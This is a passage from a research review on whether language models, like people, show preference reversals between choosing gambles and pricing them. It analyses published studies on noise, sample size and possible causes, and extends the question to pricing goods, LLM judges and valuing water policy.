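Direct valuations of the $-bet were much noisier than those of the P-bet. The standard deviation of each person's four answers averaged £4.32 for the $-bet and £0.88 for the P-bet. But direct valuations of the $-bet were also far higher than the values inferred from choices, averaging £18.32 compared with £6.55. For the P-bet, the two averages were £8.87 and £8.18.

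These results fail even the weakest test by O'Donoghue and colleagues of whether symmetric noise could explain them. Under such noise, the share of people choosing the P-bet (the safer gamble) can exceed the share valuing it more highly by at most 50 percentage points, however much people differ. Here, people chose the P-bet 80% of the time, but only about 14% gave it the higher median valuation, a gap of 66 points.

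People's valuations were also consistent across bets, since those who gave unusually high values to this $-bet did the same for another $-bet (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean exactly the same order). But the gap between a person's direct valuations of the $-bet and the P-bet was unrelated to the gap inferred from their choices (a correlation of 0.005). Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and valuing involve different mental processes. The main limitation is that the experiment tested only one pair of bets both ways, though direct valuations of the pair from their first experiment were similarly high for the $-bet.

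### A noise model fitted to individuals

Collins and James tested whether Pavlo Blavatskyy's model of noise could reproduce the number of reversals in their experiment. In this model, each person has one utility function but doesn't always act on it. The person is more likely to choose the better gamble when its advantage is larger, and never chooses one that is plainly worse. A valuation is the result of many imprecise comparisons between the gamble and different sums of money, and these comparisons can produce more reversals in one direction than the other.

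The model was fitted to each of the 60 subjects, using their choices and both kinds of valuation. The table gives reversals as a percentage of all choices.

| Form of the valuation | Standard: predicted / observed | Opposite: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 20.6 / 45.0 | 20.3 / 2.7 |
| Probability of winning a prize | 22.9 / 17.0 | 9.6 / 10.3 |

When people answered in probabilities, the noise model's predictions were fairly close to the observed results. When they answered in cash, it predicted nearly equal numbers of standard and opposite reversals, but standard reversals were about 17 times as common. Collins and James argue that noise explains the reversals that remain with probability answers, and that the form of the answer explains the additional reversals with cash.

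They also fitted the model separately to each task. People who were noisier in one task tended to be noisier in the others, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.64. But a person's estimated caution in one task did not predict their caution in another, although it should have if preferences were stable. The model is only one account of noise, though, and it doesn't account for some mistakes people made, such as choosing a plainly worse gamble.

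### Applying the test to language models

The rest of this section is our own analysis of the averages published with the 2026 model study. Repeated calls to one model are more like one person answering many times than many people answering once each. Differences between people therefore can't explain a mismatch within a cell (one model, reasoning setting, prompt format and pair of gambles), so p and q should be on the same side of one half in each cell. The exception would be a model that answered as a cautious character in some calls and a bold one in others, because its answers would then be more like those of different people.

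The study's inconsistency rate already contains this test. With a little algebra, its formula becomes:

inconsistency rate = 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

The inconsistency rate is below 50% if p and q are both above or both below one half, and above 50% if one is above and the other below. So a stable preference with symmetric noise can't explain a cell whose true inconsistency rate is above 50%.

Tied prices alone can't produce a false positive here, because they give a rate of exactly 50%. When a model mostly chooses the P-bet, the rate can exceed 50% only if the $-bet gets the higher price more often than the P-bet does.

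The average reversal rates, 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest, don't by themselves rule out noise. A single cell with p = 0.82 and q = 0.525 would have almost exactly the average rates of standard and opposite reversals at the lowest setting, and one with p = 0.93 and q = 0.73 would do the same at the highest. In both cells, the model would have a stable preference for the P-bet but noisier prices than choices.

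However, noise is an unconvincing explanation at the lowest setting, because the average of 48.4% is so close to the 50% limit. If no cell had a true rate above 50%, most would have to be only slightly below it. Any cells with fairly consistent answers would have much lower rates, so others would have to be above the limit. For example, if a quarter of the cells had a rate of 30%, the rest would have to average about 54.5%. It seems likely that some cells did have low rates, because some pairs gave the P-bet the higher expected value, which should have encouraged models both to choose it and to price it higher. The rates for individual cells would show whether any were above 50%. At the highest setting, the average is low enough that every cell could be below 50%.

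The table of noisy players suggests another check. If pricing is the noisier task, opposite reversals should outnumber standard ones in the cells where a model prefers the $-bet. If standard reversals are more common there too, noisy pricing can't explain the result.

### What ten answers can show

The study's lower bound, |p − q|, tends to be too high in small samples. If a model chooses at random and draws its prices for both gambles from the same range, the true p and q are both 0.5. But with only ten choices and ten prices per gamble, the observed values will rarely both be 0.5. Taking the absolute value makes every difference positive, so the errors can't cancel out.

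The size of this bias follows from the variance of each estimate, which measures how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment:

- The variance of the observed p is 0.25/10 = 0.025.
- The variance of the observed q is 21/1,200 = 0.0175, if no prices tie. (With n prices per gamble, the formula is (2n + 1)/(12n²).)
- The variance of the difference is the sum, 0.0425, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.206.
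- For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.16.

Chance alone would therefore produce an average lower bound of about 16%, even though the true value is zero. More answers reduce the bias, but slowly:

| Answers to each question | Average of \|p − q\| from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

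The bias is much smaller when the true gap between p and q is large. If they differ by 0.3, the bias adds only about 0.01. The reported lower bounds of 34.2% and 27.1% are therefore too high to be mainly an artefact of small samples, but they are probably somewhat inflated.

The signed gap, p − q, is the surplus of standard over opposite reversals. It doesn't have this problem, because positive and negative errors cancel out across cells. It averaged 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest, with a standard error of at most about two points over 112 cells. Sampling error therefore can't explain the surplus, although a real difference in noise between choosing and pricing still could.

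Ten answers are also too few to test most cells individually. A model choosing at random has a 5.5% chance of picking the P-bet at least eight times out of ten, so a cell would need at least nine P-bet choices to be convincing. The $-bet would also need to be priced higher in roughly three-quarters of the comparisons. Even then, a few of the 112 cells could meet both conditions by chance.

An experiment would need roughly 100 to 150 prices for each gamble to reliably detect a less extreme mismatch, such as p = 0.8 and q = 0.4. Repeating the main format for all four models and both settings, with 100 answers to every question, would take 67,200 calls. Researchers could also compare each model's usual choice with its median prices, as Loomes and Pogrebna did with people. The existing data would allow a rough version of this comparison.

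If researchers asked for the choice and both prices in one conversation, they could count actual reversals and see whether a model that makes an unusual choice goes on to give prices that match it. With separate answers, they can only calculate how often the answers would conflict, however large the sample. But in a single conversation the model could see its first answer and adjust the others to fit, so researchers would have to vary the order of the questions and compare the results with those from separate calls.

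## What might cause the reversal in a language model?

Nobody has isolated the cause. The 2026 reversal study varied only the reasoning setting and the prompt format, which isn't enough to tell one cause from another. A model may weigh prizes and probabilities differently when choosing than when pricing. It may be copying people, or judging a gamble differently when the gamble is presented alone. Or it may calculate its prices but choose by impression. Several of these could be true at once.

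### Nothing is paid, so the payment procedure can't be at fault

One family of explanations for the reversal in people doesn't apply to a model that names a hypothetical selling price. In examples like Karni and Safra's, people misstate their prices because the random offer makes each price part of a larger gamble. With a hypothetical price, nobody draws an offer, no sale follows, and no other answer affects the payout, so even a model that violated the independence axiom would gain nothing by misstating its price.

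The lack of payment doesn't make the prices truthful, though. Economists who use surveys to value things like clean water have the same problem. They check whether respondents do best by answering truthfully (incentive compatibility) and whether they think their answers will affect anything (consequentiality). *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) argues for applying both ideas to language models. A one-off question about an imaginary gamble meets neither condition.

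The available evidence is against the idea that a model haggles out of habit because its training text describes many sellers who ask for too much. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) asked small open-weight models for the least they would accept for items such as a mug or a notebook, and the most they would pay for the same items. People usually set the selling price higher than the buying price, but all the models set it lower. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's selling prices averaged $5.17 and its buying prices $7.89.

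Tak and colleagues wondered whether the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted, so they tested a prompt in which the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. The average selling price was $4.13, compared with $3.84 when the prompt said the owner wanted to get rid of the item. Both were far below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set a "fair" price instead of the best one they can get.

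These were household goods, and the models were much smaller than those in the reversal study. But if larger models show the same pattern, a seller's mark-up can't explain why they price $-bets so high. We also can't assume that asking for buying prices would reduce reversals in models, as it did in people.

### The question may favour prizes or probabilities

A model predicts text, so asking it for a dollar figure might make it give more weight to the dollar prizes in the prompt. This would be a version of scale compatibility that doesn't depend on human psychology. A choice question doesn't ask for a dollar figure, so the model might give more weight to the probabilities.

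Small cues can change what models choose. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), prompts presented a purchase as either practical or pleasurable. Every model chose the premium option more often with the pleasurable cue, on average more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one had the largest effect, a 248% increase. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had the smallest, 36%.

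Changes in layout seem to matter less. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make bookings, presented the same choices to six models in several formats. One listed the price first, and another asked for reasoning before the answer. The format affected how consistently a model chose the option it favored, but not which option that was. A change in consistency alone can't make a model usually choose the P-bet but usually price the $-bet higher. However, naming a price is a bigger change than reordering a list, and neither of these experiments tested it.

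An older form of this explanation says that people start from the prize when they value a gamble and don't adjust down far enough. Bose (*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, 2026) looked for a similar effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by showing it an irrelevant number before it estimated a quantity. The number had no effect when the quantity was a real one the model knew, but when the quantity was invented, the model more or less repeated the number, which is arguably sensible when there is nothing else to go on. People typically end up about halfway between these extremes. A model can work out a gamble's expected value, so this result suggests that the prize should have little effect on a model that does the arithmetic, though the effect on a model that guesses is less clear.

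### The model may copy people, or recognise the experiment

Models learn from text about human behaviour, which probably includes accounts of preference reversals. A model could have picked up a human habit, such as overvaluing long shots. Or it could recognise the experiment and give answers that fit the experimenter's apparent hypothesis.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy people's preferences. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, so the models could not already prefer one. They told the models that the currencies were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In half the sessions, the currencies swapped roles.

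The model then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with equal chances, so it was always worth 10. The sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 of one currency. When the sure amount was 10, following the crowd cost nothing, and 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it was in the popular currency. When the sure amount was 5, following the crowd cost half the money, and 17.0% still did so.

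In another version, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This isn't evidence that they like Tenits more, since anyone would rather have 12 than 11 of two equal things. The models still copied the supposed preference about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o treated it as a real preference in every written answer. Sample size made no difference either. In a separate experiment on loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains), the models copied the reported behaviour of 43 people as much as that of 10,583.

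Yechiam and Tarabeih also had the models read the abstract of a scientific paper about loss aversion before accepting or rejecting a series of coin-flip bets. One abstract reported that people weigh losses almost twice as much as gains. After reading it, GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as much as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it read no abstract. After an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, the figure was 1.04. The abstracts had a much smaller effect on Qwen, which weighed losses 1.17 times as much as gains after the first and 1.05 times after the second.

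So a paper that describes a bias can make a model more biased. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the effect came from following that instruction. More importantly, the reports were in the models' context. This explanation of reversals requires papers in the training data to have the same effect, which the experiments don't show.

If models do copy human reversals, they should do so most when the two gambles have nearly equal expected values, because a reversal then loses little expected value. But random variation and tied prices would also produce the most inconsistency in those pairs.

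Recognition is easier to test, because an experimenter can tell the model which experiment it is in. Bose did this for the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains, but gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. With no label, gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time, and the wording changed how often it did so by only 2 percentage points. When the prompt named the experiment, the difference rose to 62 points. It was even larger, 79 points, in an invented scenario, so the model wasn't just reciting the textbook figures, though this result comes from only one scenario.

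Naming an experiment doesn't change every model's behavior. In Bose's version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, the model saw several others give the same wrong answer to an easy question. Naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate from zero to 83%, but two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name.

The questions in the reversal study asked for a preference or a selling price, so Bose's unlabelled prompts are the closer comparison, and those prompts produced almost no framing effect. A model might still recognise a P-bet and a $-bet without a label. Bose didn't test whether such cues are enough to produce an effect, or whether the wrong label would make a model produce the wrong effect.

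A model may recognise an experiment without reproducing its result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the materials from classic studies and then asked whether they knew the source. In one study, people had judged whether harmful and helpful side effects were intentional. DeepSeek V3.2 identified it every time and GPT-OSS-120b only 5% of the time, but both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In another, an investment game that depends on trust, DeepSeek identified the study in 95% of runs and GPT-OSS in 65%, but neither reproduced the result well. Rewording the materials made little difference in either study. This check covered only two models and two studies, neither about preference reversals.

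Recognition therefore looks like a weak explanation for reversals in unlabelled prompts. Copying a general human habit is harder to rule out, because it predicts that models will do whatever people do. A good test would replace money with something unfamiliar, such as crates of an invented mineral, and ask for prices in crates. Copying would become more plausible if models reversed only with money, whereas the form of the question would be the more likely cause if they also reversed with crates. Labelling some prompts correctly, some incorrectly and some not at all would test recognition in the same experiment.

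### The model may judge a gamble differently when it sees it alone

A choice question shows two gambles, but each price question in the reversal study showed only one. The reversal might therefore come from the difference between comparing options and judging one alone, rather than between choosing and pricing.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg found that isolation can have a large effect. They had ten models rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They then fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to some power. If the power is 1, a £10 win gets ten times the rating of a £1 win, but if it is 0.1, only about 1.3 times.

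When nine of the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the powers were between 0.01 and 0.37. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also in the reversal study, rated even wins of £2 or less at an average of 76% of the top rating. The tenth model, a base model not trained to follow instructions, showed the same strong curvature in an earlier dataset.

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in further conditions. When these models rated all the sums in one prompt, the powers rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which makes the curve nearly a straight line. When they rated the sums one at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the powers fell in between, at roughly 0.34 to 0.56. A stock-trading version gave the same ordering. Rating everything in one prompt also changes the answer format, but showing the earlier ratings raised the powers without changing the format,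 so comparison itself probably matters.

Applied directly to gambles, though, this finding predicts the opposite of the standard reversal. Suppose the P-bet has a prize of $4 and the $-bet a prize of $40, and a model uses a power of 0.95 when it compares them and 0.2 when it prices each one alone. It chooses the $-bet, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.903. But it prices the P-bet higher, at $2.22, compared with less than a tenth of a cent for the $-bet. Strong curvature lowers the $-bet's value relative to the P-bet's because it makes a large prize seem hardly better than a modest one.

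Prices may not follow the same curve as feelings. The rating scale stopped at 50, so a model that rated small wins highly had little room left to rate large ones higher, whereas a price has no such limit. Marks and Vollberg also tested whether the models' own ratings could explain their choices between gambles and sure sums, and found that the ratings did not reliably explain them better than the money amounts did. They don't conclude that feelings and choices draw on separate values, because a choice always involves a comparison and the models rated each outcome in isolation.

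Comparison may also make models less likely to copy people. Yechiam and Tarabeih ran a version of their coin-flip experiment in which GPT-4o answered about all the bets at once. In that version, the prompt's description of people's behaviour affected the model's answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so that copying people cost nothing on average.

Researchers could test this explanation by asking the model to price both gambles in one prompt, without asking it to choose. If the prices then agree with choices made in separate calls, pricing the gambles separately probably caused the reversal. If the model still prices the $-bet higher, the cause must be the difference between pricing and choosing.

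### The model may calculate one answer and guess the other

A question about price looks like a maths problem, while a question about preference looks more like a request for an opinion. A model might therefore price both gambles at their expected values but choose the one that seems safer. There is some evidence for each part of this explanation. GPT-4o's stated certainty equivalents were almost equal to expected value, and most of the models Marks and Vollberg tested took the sure option when it had the same expected value as the gamble. Nobody has shown both in the same model on the same gambles.

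Reasoning seems to push models towards calculation. Tak and colleagues tested whether models obey the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, they checked whether a model made the same choice after the options swapped places, and whether it ever preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often. Some of the prompts told the models to maximise their money, so those tests partly measured how well the models followed instructions.

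In a separate set of choices between a gamble and a sure sum, the prompts gave no goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure sum. Models without reasoning were often only slightly more likely to gamble when the gamble was worth more.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar split among 20 models. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal maximiser of expected payoff, while those of leading conversational models correlated at below 0.5. Conversational models were also much more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Ge and colleagues compared differently trained versions of the same open models and traced the split mainly to training in mathematical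 reasoning. However, they used only three basic pairs of gambles.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. These results may be compatible, because Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the ideal maximiser.

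A model that always computed expected value would not reverse its preferences, yet a lot of inconsistency remained at the highest reasoning settings. Unless all of it came from tied prices, the models must sometimes have used something other than expected value. More reasoning could also fail to help if it leads a model to use expected value when pricing options but to favor the safer one when choosing between them.

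A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what causes the reversal. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should say it was indifferent, but then answered $30.

Researchers would do better to control the calculation directly, by telling a model to work out expected values before it answers and varying this instruction separately for choices and prices. If switching between methods causes reversals, they should be most common when the model calculates only for prices, and rare when it calculates for both or neither. If the wording of the question causes them, they should remain common when the model calculates for neither.

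### Two tests that nobody seems to have run

Two methods from research on people, the sure-amount diagnostic and probability equivalents, would further narrow the possible causes. The sure-amount diagnostic offers a choice between each gamble and a sure sum that lies between the two gambles' prices. Nobody appears to have published results from either method on a language model with P-bets and $-bets.

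They would be most useful together, because the sure-amount diagnostic can't always separate a model that overweights prizes from one that calculates. Suppose the P-bet is an 80% chance of $10, worth $8 on average, and the $-bet is a 30% chance of $30, worth $9. One imaginary model uses the weighting formula from research on people, and its weight on probability is 0.8 for cash prices and 1.2 for choices and probability answers. The other calculates whenever it must give a number, but when it chooses between options whose expected values are within a dollar of each other, it picks the safer one.

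| | Weights depend on the question | Calculates numbers, chooses cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between the gambles | P-bet | P-bet |
| Cash price of the P-bet | $8.37 | $8.00 |
| Cash price of the $-bet | $11.45 | $9.00 |
| Choice between $8.50 and either gamble | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| Chance of $30 that matches the P-bet | 32.0% | 26.7% |
| Chance of $30 that matches the $-bet | 30.0% | 30.0% |

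Both models make a standard reversal when they answer in cash. Both also prefer $8.50 to the $-bet, so the sure-amount diagnostic would count the $-bet as overpriced for both, even though the cautious model priced it at exactly its expected value. Asking for answers in probabilities distinguishes the models, because the reversal disappears in the one whose weights depend on the question but remains in the cautious one, which calculates. Their cash prices also differ, since only the model with question-dependent weights prices the $-bet well above its expected value. Researchers could check these prices in the data from the 2026 reversal study without running new calls.

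Neither test would rule out copying, because a model that imitates people should also show the human pattern when it answers in probabilities. Ruling out copying would still require a test with unfamiliar prizes.

The closest existing experiment is one of Tak and colleagues' axiom tests. Each model chose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The chance at which a model switches to the gamble is its probability equivalent for $20. Tak and colleagues used the test only to check that each model switched once. They also told the models to maximise their money. To study reversals, researchers could drop that instruction, replace the $20 with a P-bet or a $-bet, and have the original gamble pay $30 or nothing.

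## Do models' choices and valuations also disagree about things other than gambles?

Models give conflicting answers about flights, hotel rooms, essays and taxes when the form of the question changes, although nobody seems to have repeated the full gamble design with other goods. In the most thorough study so far, the conflicting answers usually differed on how much better one option was, and only occasionally on which was better.

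### Pricing flights, apartments and hotel rooms

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate what a described user would pay for things. One user, for example, mainly wanted a short trip and would pay somewhat more for a faster flight. The models answered two kinds of question, each in a separate call:

- **Item questions** described one flight, apartment or hotel room without a price, and asked for the most the user would pay for it.
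- **Offer-pair questions** described two items with their prices, and asked how much to add to the second price to make the two offers equally good for the user. A negative answer meant that the second offer had to get cheaper.

Programs that shop on someone's behalf can use answers like these to estimate the person's utility function and then pick the option that scores highest. This works only if one function fits the answers. Ford and colleagues stated this requirement as a hypothesis that every item has a fixed dollar value, an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, and the model's average answer to every question matches what these values imply. The hypothesis allows any item values, so if it fails, the reason can't be a bad formula for how travel time or floor space affects value.

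Suppose flight A costs $200 and flight B, which is faster, costs $300. On average, a model answers that the user would pay at most $260 for A and at most $390 for B. These valuations exceed the prices by $60 for A and $90 for B, so B's price could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. But when the model sees both offers together, its average answer is that B's price could rise by only $10. The two results differ by $20, or 8% of the average listed price, but both imply that B is the better offer. A direct answer of −$10 would instead have implied that A was better.

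The fitting test uses all the answers together to find the item values that minimize the squared errors from the averages. In this example, the best values are $266.67 for A and $383.33 for B, which miss each of the three averages by $6.67. Random variation between calls would produce some error even if the hypothesis were true, so Ford and colleagues simulated 2,000 sets of answers in which the fitted values were exactly right and the random variation matched that in the model's real answers. They rejected the hypothesis if the simulated errors were almost never as large as the real one.

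They used 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms, with three user descriptions for each type of item. They tested each of the nine resulting groups of questions separately. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, for a total of 4,500 calls.

| Model | Groups that no single utility fits (of 9) | Direct and price-based differences disagree (of 48) | They also favour opposite offers (of 48) |
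|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 41 (85.4%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 37 (77.1%) | 4 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 40 (83.3%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 | 31 (64.6%) | 2 (4.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 42 (87.5%) | 5 (10.4%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 | 20 (41.7%) | 1 (2.1%) |

The claim that one utility fits within every group failed for all six models. Qwen looks the most consistent, probably because its answers were noisier, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. For flights, Qwen had the largest average error of the six models, $18.40, and the claim failed in one of its three groups, while Gemini had the smallest error, $7.70, and the claim failed in all three.

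After fitting, the remaining errors were fairly small for flights and apartments, at 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical listed price, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

### Different amounts, usually the same order

Across the six models, the direct answer did not match the gap between the two stated prices in 211 of 288 comparisons, but the two methods favoured opposite offers in only 19.

Preferences reversed more often for flights and apartments than for hotels, even though large disagreements between choices and valuations were more common for hotels. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, the two methods differed by at least a quarter of the average listed price, even after allowing for sampling error, but only one comparison reversed. For flights and apartments, nine of 216 comparisons differed by that much, and 18 reversed. The hotel rooms had ratings of 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or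 $1,000 a night. These offers were probably so far apart in value that even a big error left the same one ahead.

We can't conclude from the low reversal rate that models are more consistent about flights than about gambles. Experimenters usually pick a P-bet and a $-bet with similar expected values, so a modest error in one price is enough to change which bet is priced higher.

The two studies also count reversals differently. Ford and colleagues counted one only if the two methods favoured different offers, each by more than sampling error could explain. The gamble study's inconsistency rate includes every conflict between individual answers, even random ones. Both studies tested GPT-5.5, but its 2.1% rate here and its much higher rate with gambles don't measure the same thing.

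The biggest difference is that Ford and colleagues never asked a model simply to choose. The answer to an offer-pair question implies a preference, because a positive number means that the second offer is better, but it is still a sum of money. Both kinds of question are therefore valuation tasks, and they would not reveal any effect that depends on choosing, such as extra weight on the most important attribute.

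The study compares pricing one item alone with pricing two offers side by side. The two methods often disagreed, which fits the idea that a model judges an option differently when it sees nothing to compare it with. But that can't be the whole explanation, because answers to the offer-pair questions also conflicted with one another. If a model values B at $30 more than A, and C at $20 more than B, it should value C at $50 more than A. Ford and colleagues ran 96 such checks on each model, and between 6.2% and 68.8% failed, depending on the model.

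In a small extra test with four pairs of offers, the difference between the two offers in each pair was split into more and more steps. GPT-OSS's average error grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. The other models' errors were also larger with sixteen steps than with two, though some levelled off or fell slightly after eight. Rounding could cause this, since a $2 error per step adds up to $32 over sixteen steps.

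### When a consistent shopper would fail the test

The hypothesis assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user no matter how many dollars they have left. Economists call this assumption quasi-linearity, and a sensible person with a limited budget can violate it.

A shopper with one stable utility function can give answers that count as a reversal in Ford and colleagues' test. Suppose she has $1,000, a logarithmic utility function for the money she has left, and maximum prices of $300 for item A and $500 for item B. If A costs $100 and B costs $310, her maximum prices make A the better bargain, by $200 to $190. But she would choose B, and its price could rise by another $47 before she was indifferent. At the listed prices she has more money left than she would after paying her maximum, so the extra cost of B reduces her utility by less.

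This resembles the loophole for buying prices in the gamble design. It is unlikely to matter much for a $220 flight, but it could for a $1,000 hotel room or an apartment at $3,400 a month. The user descriptions gave no income, so a model might assume different budgets in different questions. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out budgets and wealth effects. They also collected no answers from people, so we can't tell from the results whether models are worse at this than the users they stand in for.

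### Grading text one answer at a time or in pairs

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers. The judge can score each answer or compare two and pick the better one. This setup resembles the gamble experiment, with scores in place of prices, and unlike Ford and colleagues' study, it includes a real choice. But the judge is assessing quality rather than expressing its own preferences, and no money is involved.

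In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count a pair of answers as having a score-comparison inconsistency if the answer with the higher score loses or ties the comparison, or if the scores are equal but one answer wins. Six of the nine possible combinations of scores and verdicts are therefore inconsistent. Only two of the six are outright reversals, and the other four involve a tie in either the scores or the comparison. This makes the resulting rate higher than a rate of strict reversals would be.

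Wang and colleagues tested judges on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from two standard benchmarks. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, scores from 1 to 5 | Inconsistent pairs, TrustJudge method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
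| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |

The TrustJudge method has the judge grade out of 100 instead of 5, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one. Averaging can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of giving each of two answers a 4 out of 5, and a 45% chance of giving the first a 5 and the second a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and 3.55.

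For Llama 3.1 70B, averaging alone cut the inconsistency rate from 23.3% to 17.1%, and the finer scale alone cut it to 17.9%. So a good part of the inconsistency came from different answers getting the same score. Prices in dollars and cents are much less coarse, so these changes would probably help less with gambles.

Training a model to reason did not make it more consistent in the one case that Wang and colleagues tested. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was inconsistent on 58.8% of pairs, twice the rate of the ordinary version. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to grade. This result doesn't contradict the drop in inconsistency that higher reasoning settings produced with gambles, because it comes from one small model and because training is different from a provider's reasoning setting.

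### Answers that are almost equally good

When models judge answers, their scores and direct comparisons disagree more often if the answers are similar in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models score each answer twice, averaged the two scores, and checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the two methods agreed on 46.2% to 77.7% of pairs, depending on the judge. When a single capable model had written all the answers, agreement fell to 20.2% to 41.5%. GPT-5-Chat had the highest agreement on both sets.

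A judge that chose between answers by tossing a coin would agree with its own scores about half the time if there were no ties. Agreement as low as 20% therefore probably reflects many ties, which don't count as agreement, so it doesn't imply a reversal rate of 80%.

Feng and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a judge that sees one answer must rely on a poorly calibrated sense of quality, whereas a judge that sees two can compare them. They also told the judges to give a verdict without explaining it first. On the easier pairs, this generally reduced agreement between scores and comparisons. On the harder pairs, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly.

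Models can choose consistently between two answers that they score almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, repeating every score and every comparison 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on average, only 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and all 50 verdicts were the same on eight pairs for one judge and ten for the other.

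A model judging two answers can consistently pick the same winner while scoring them almost equally, much as a model can give two gambles the same price but always choose the safer one. The choice may reflect a small difference in quality that the scores don't capture, or something unrelated to quality, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

Such near-ties may not matter much in practice. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that add most to measured inconsistency often matter least for getting the overall ranking right.

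Studies of judges also lack an equivalent of the P-bet and the $-bet, so their mismatch rates combine both directions. A study closer to the gamble experiments would sort the answers by a feature such as length and check whether longer answers win comparisons more often than their scores imply.

### Voting on a tax or naming the maximum

Economists can value clean water by asking people to vote on a policy at a stated cost, or by asking for the most they would pay. Alexander and Kling asked language models both questions, using a published survey about rivers and lakes. The model advised a household on a policy that would improve water quality in return for an annual tax for five years. In the voting version, the tax ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year, and the model had to end its answer with yes or no.

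Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. When asked for the highest tax the household should accept, its median answer was between $575 and $1,650, depending on the policy. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000, but its median answers for the highest acceptable tax were between $400 and $1,200.

The household's income was $100,000 in the question about the maximum. This difference can't explain the contradiction, since a richer household should be willing to pay more, not less.

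Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to comparing a model's choice with the price it gives for the same thing. But the model chooses between a policy and no policy, which resembles choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. The study can show that a model's stated value for a policy doesn't match its choices, but not that the model chooses one of two policies and values the other more.

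Haiku's stated maximums were too low for its votes, which is the opposite of the usual mismatch in people, who tend to overprice the $-bet compared with their choices. One possible reason is that Haiku tends to say yes. Alexander and Kling have so far tested only prompts that list "No" first, so they can't rule out an effect of the wording or the order of the options.

The wording of the valuation question made a large difference to the answers. When the models could reason before naming a maximum, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as high as when it gave only a number, and GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as high. This sensitivity to wording makes a gap between voting and valuing harder to interpret.

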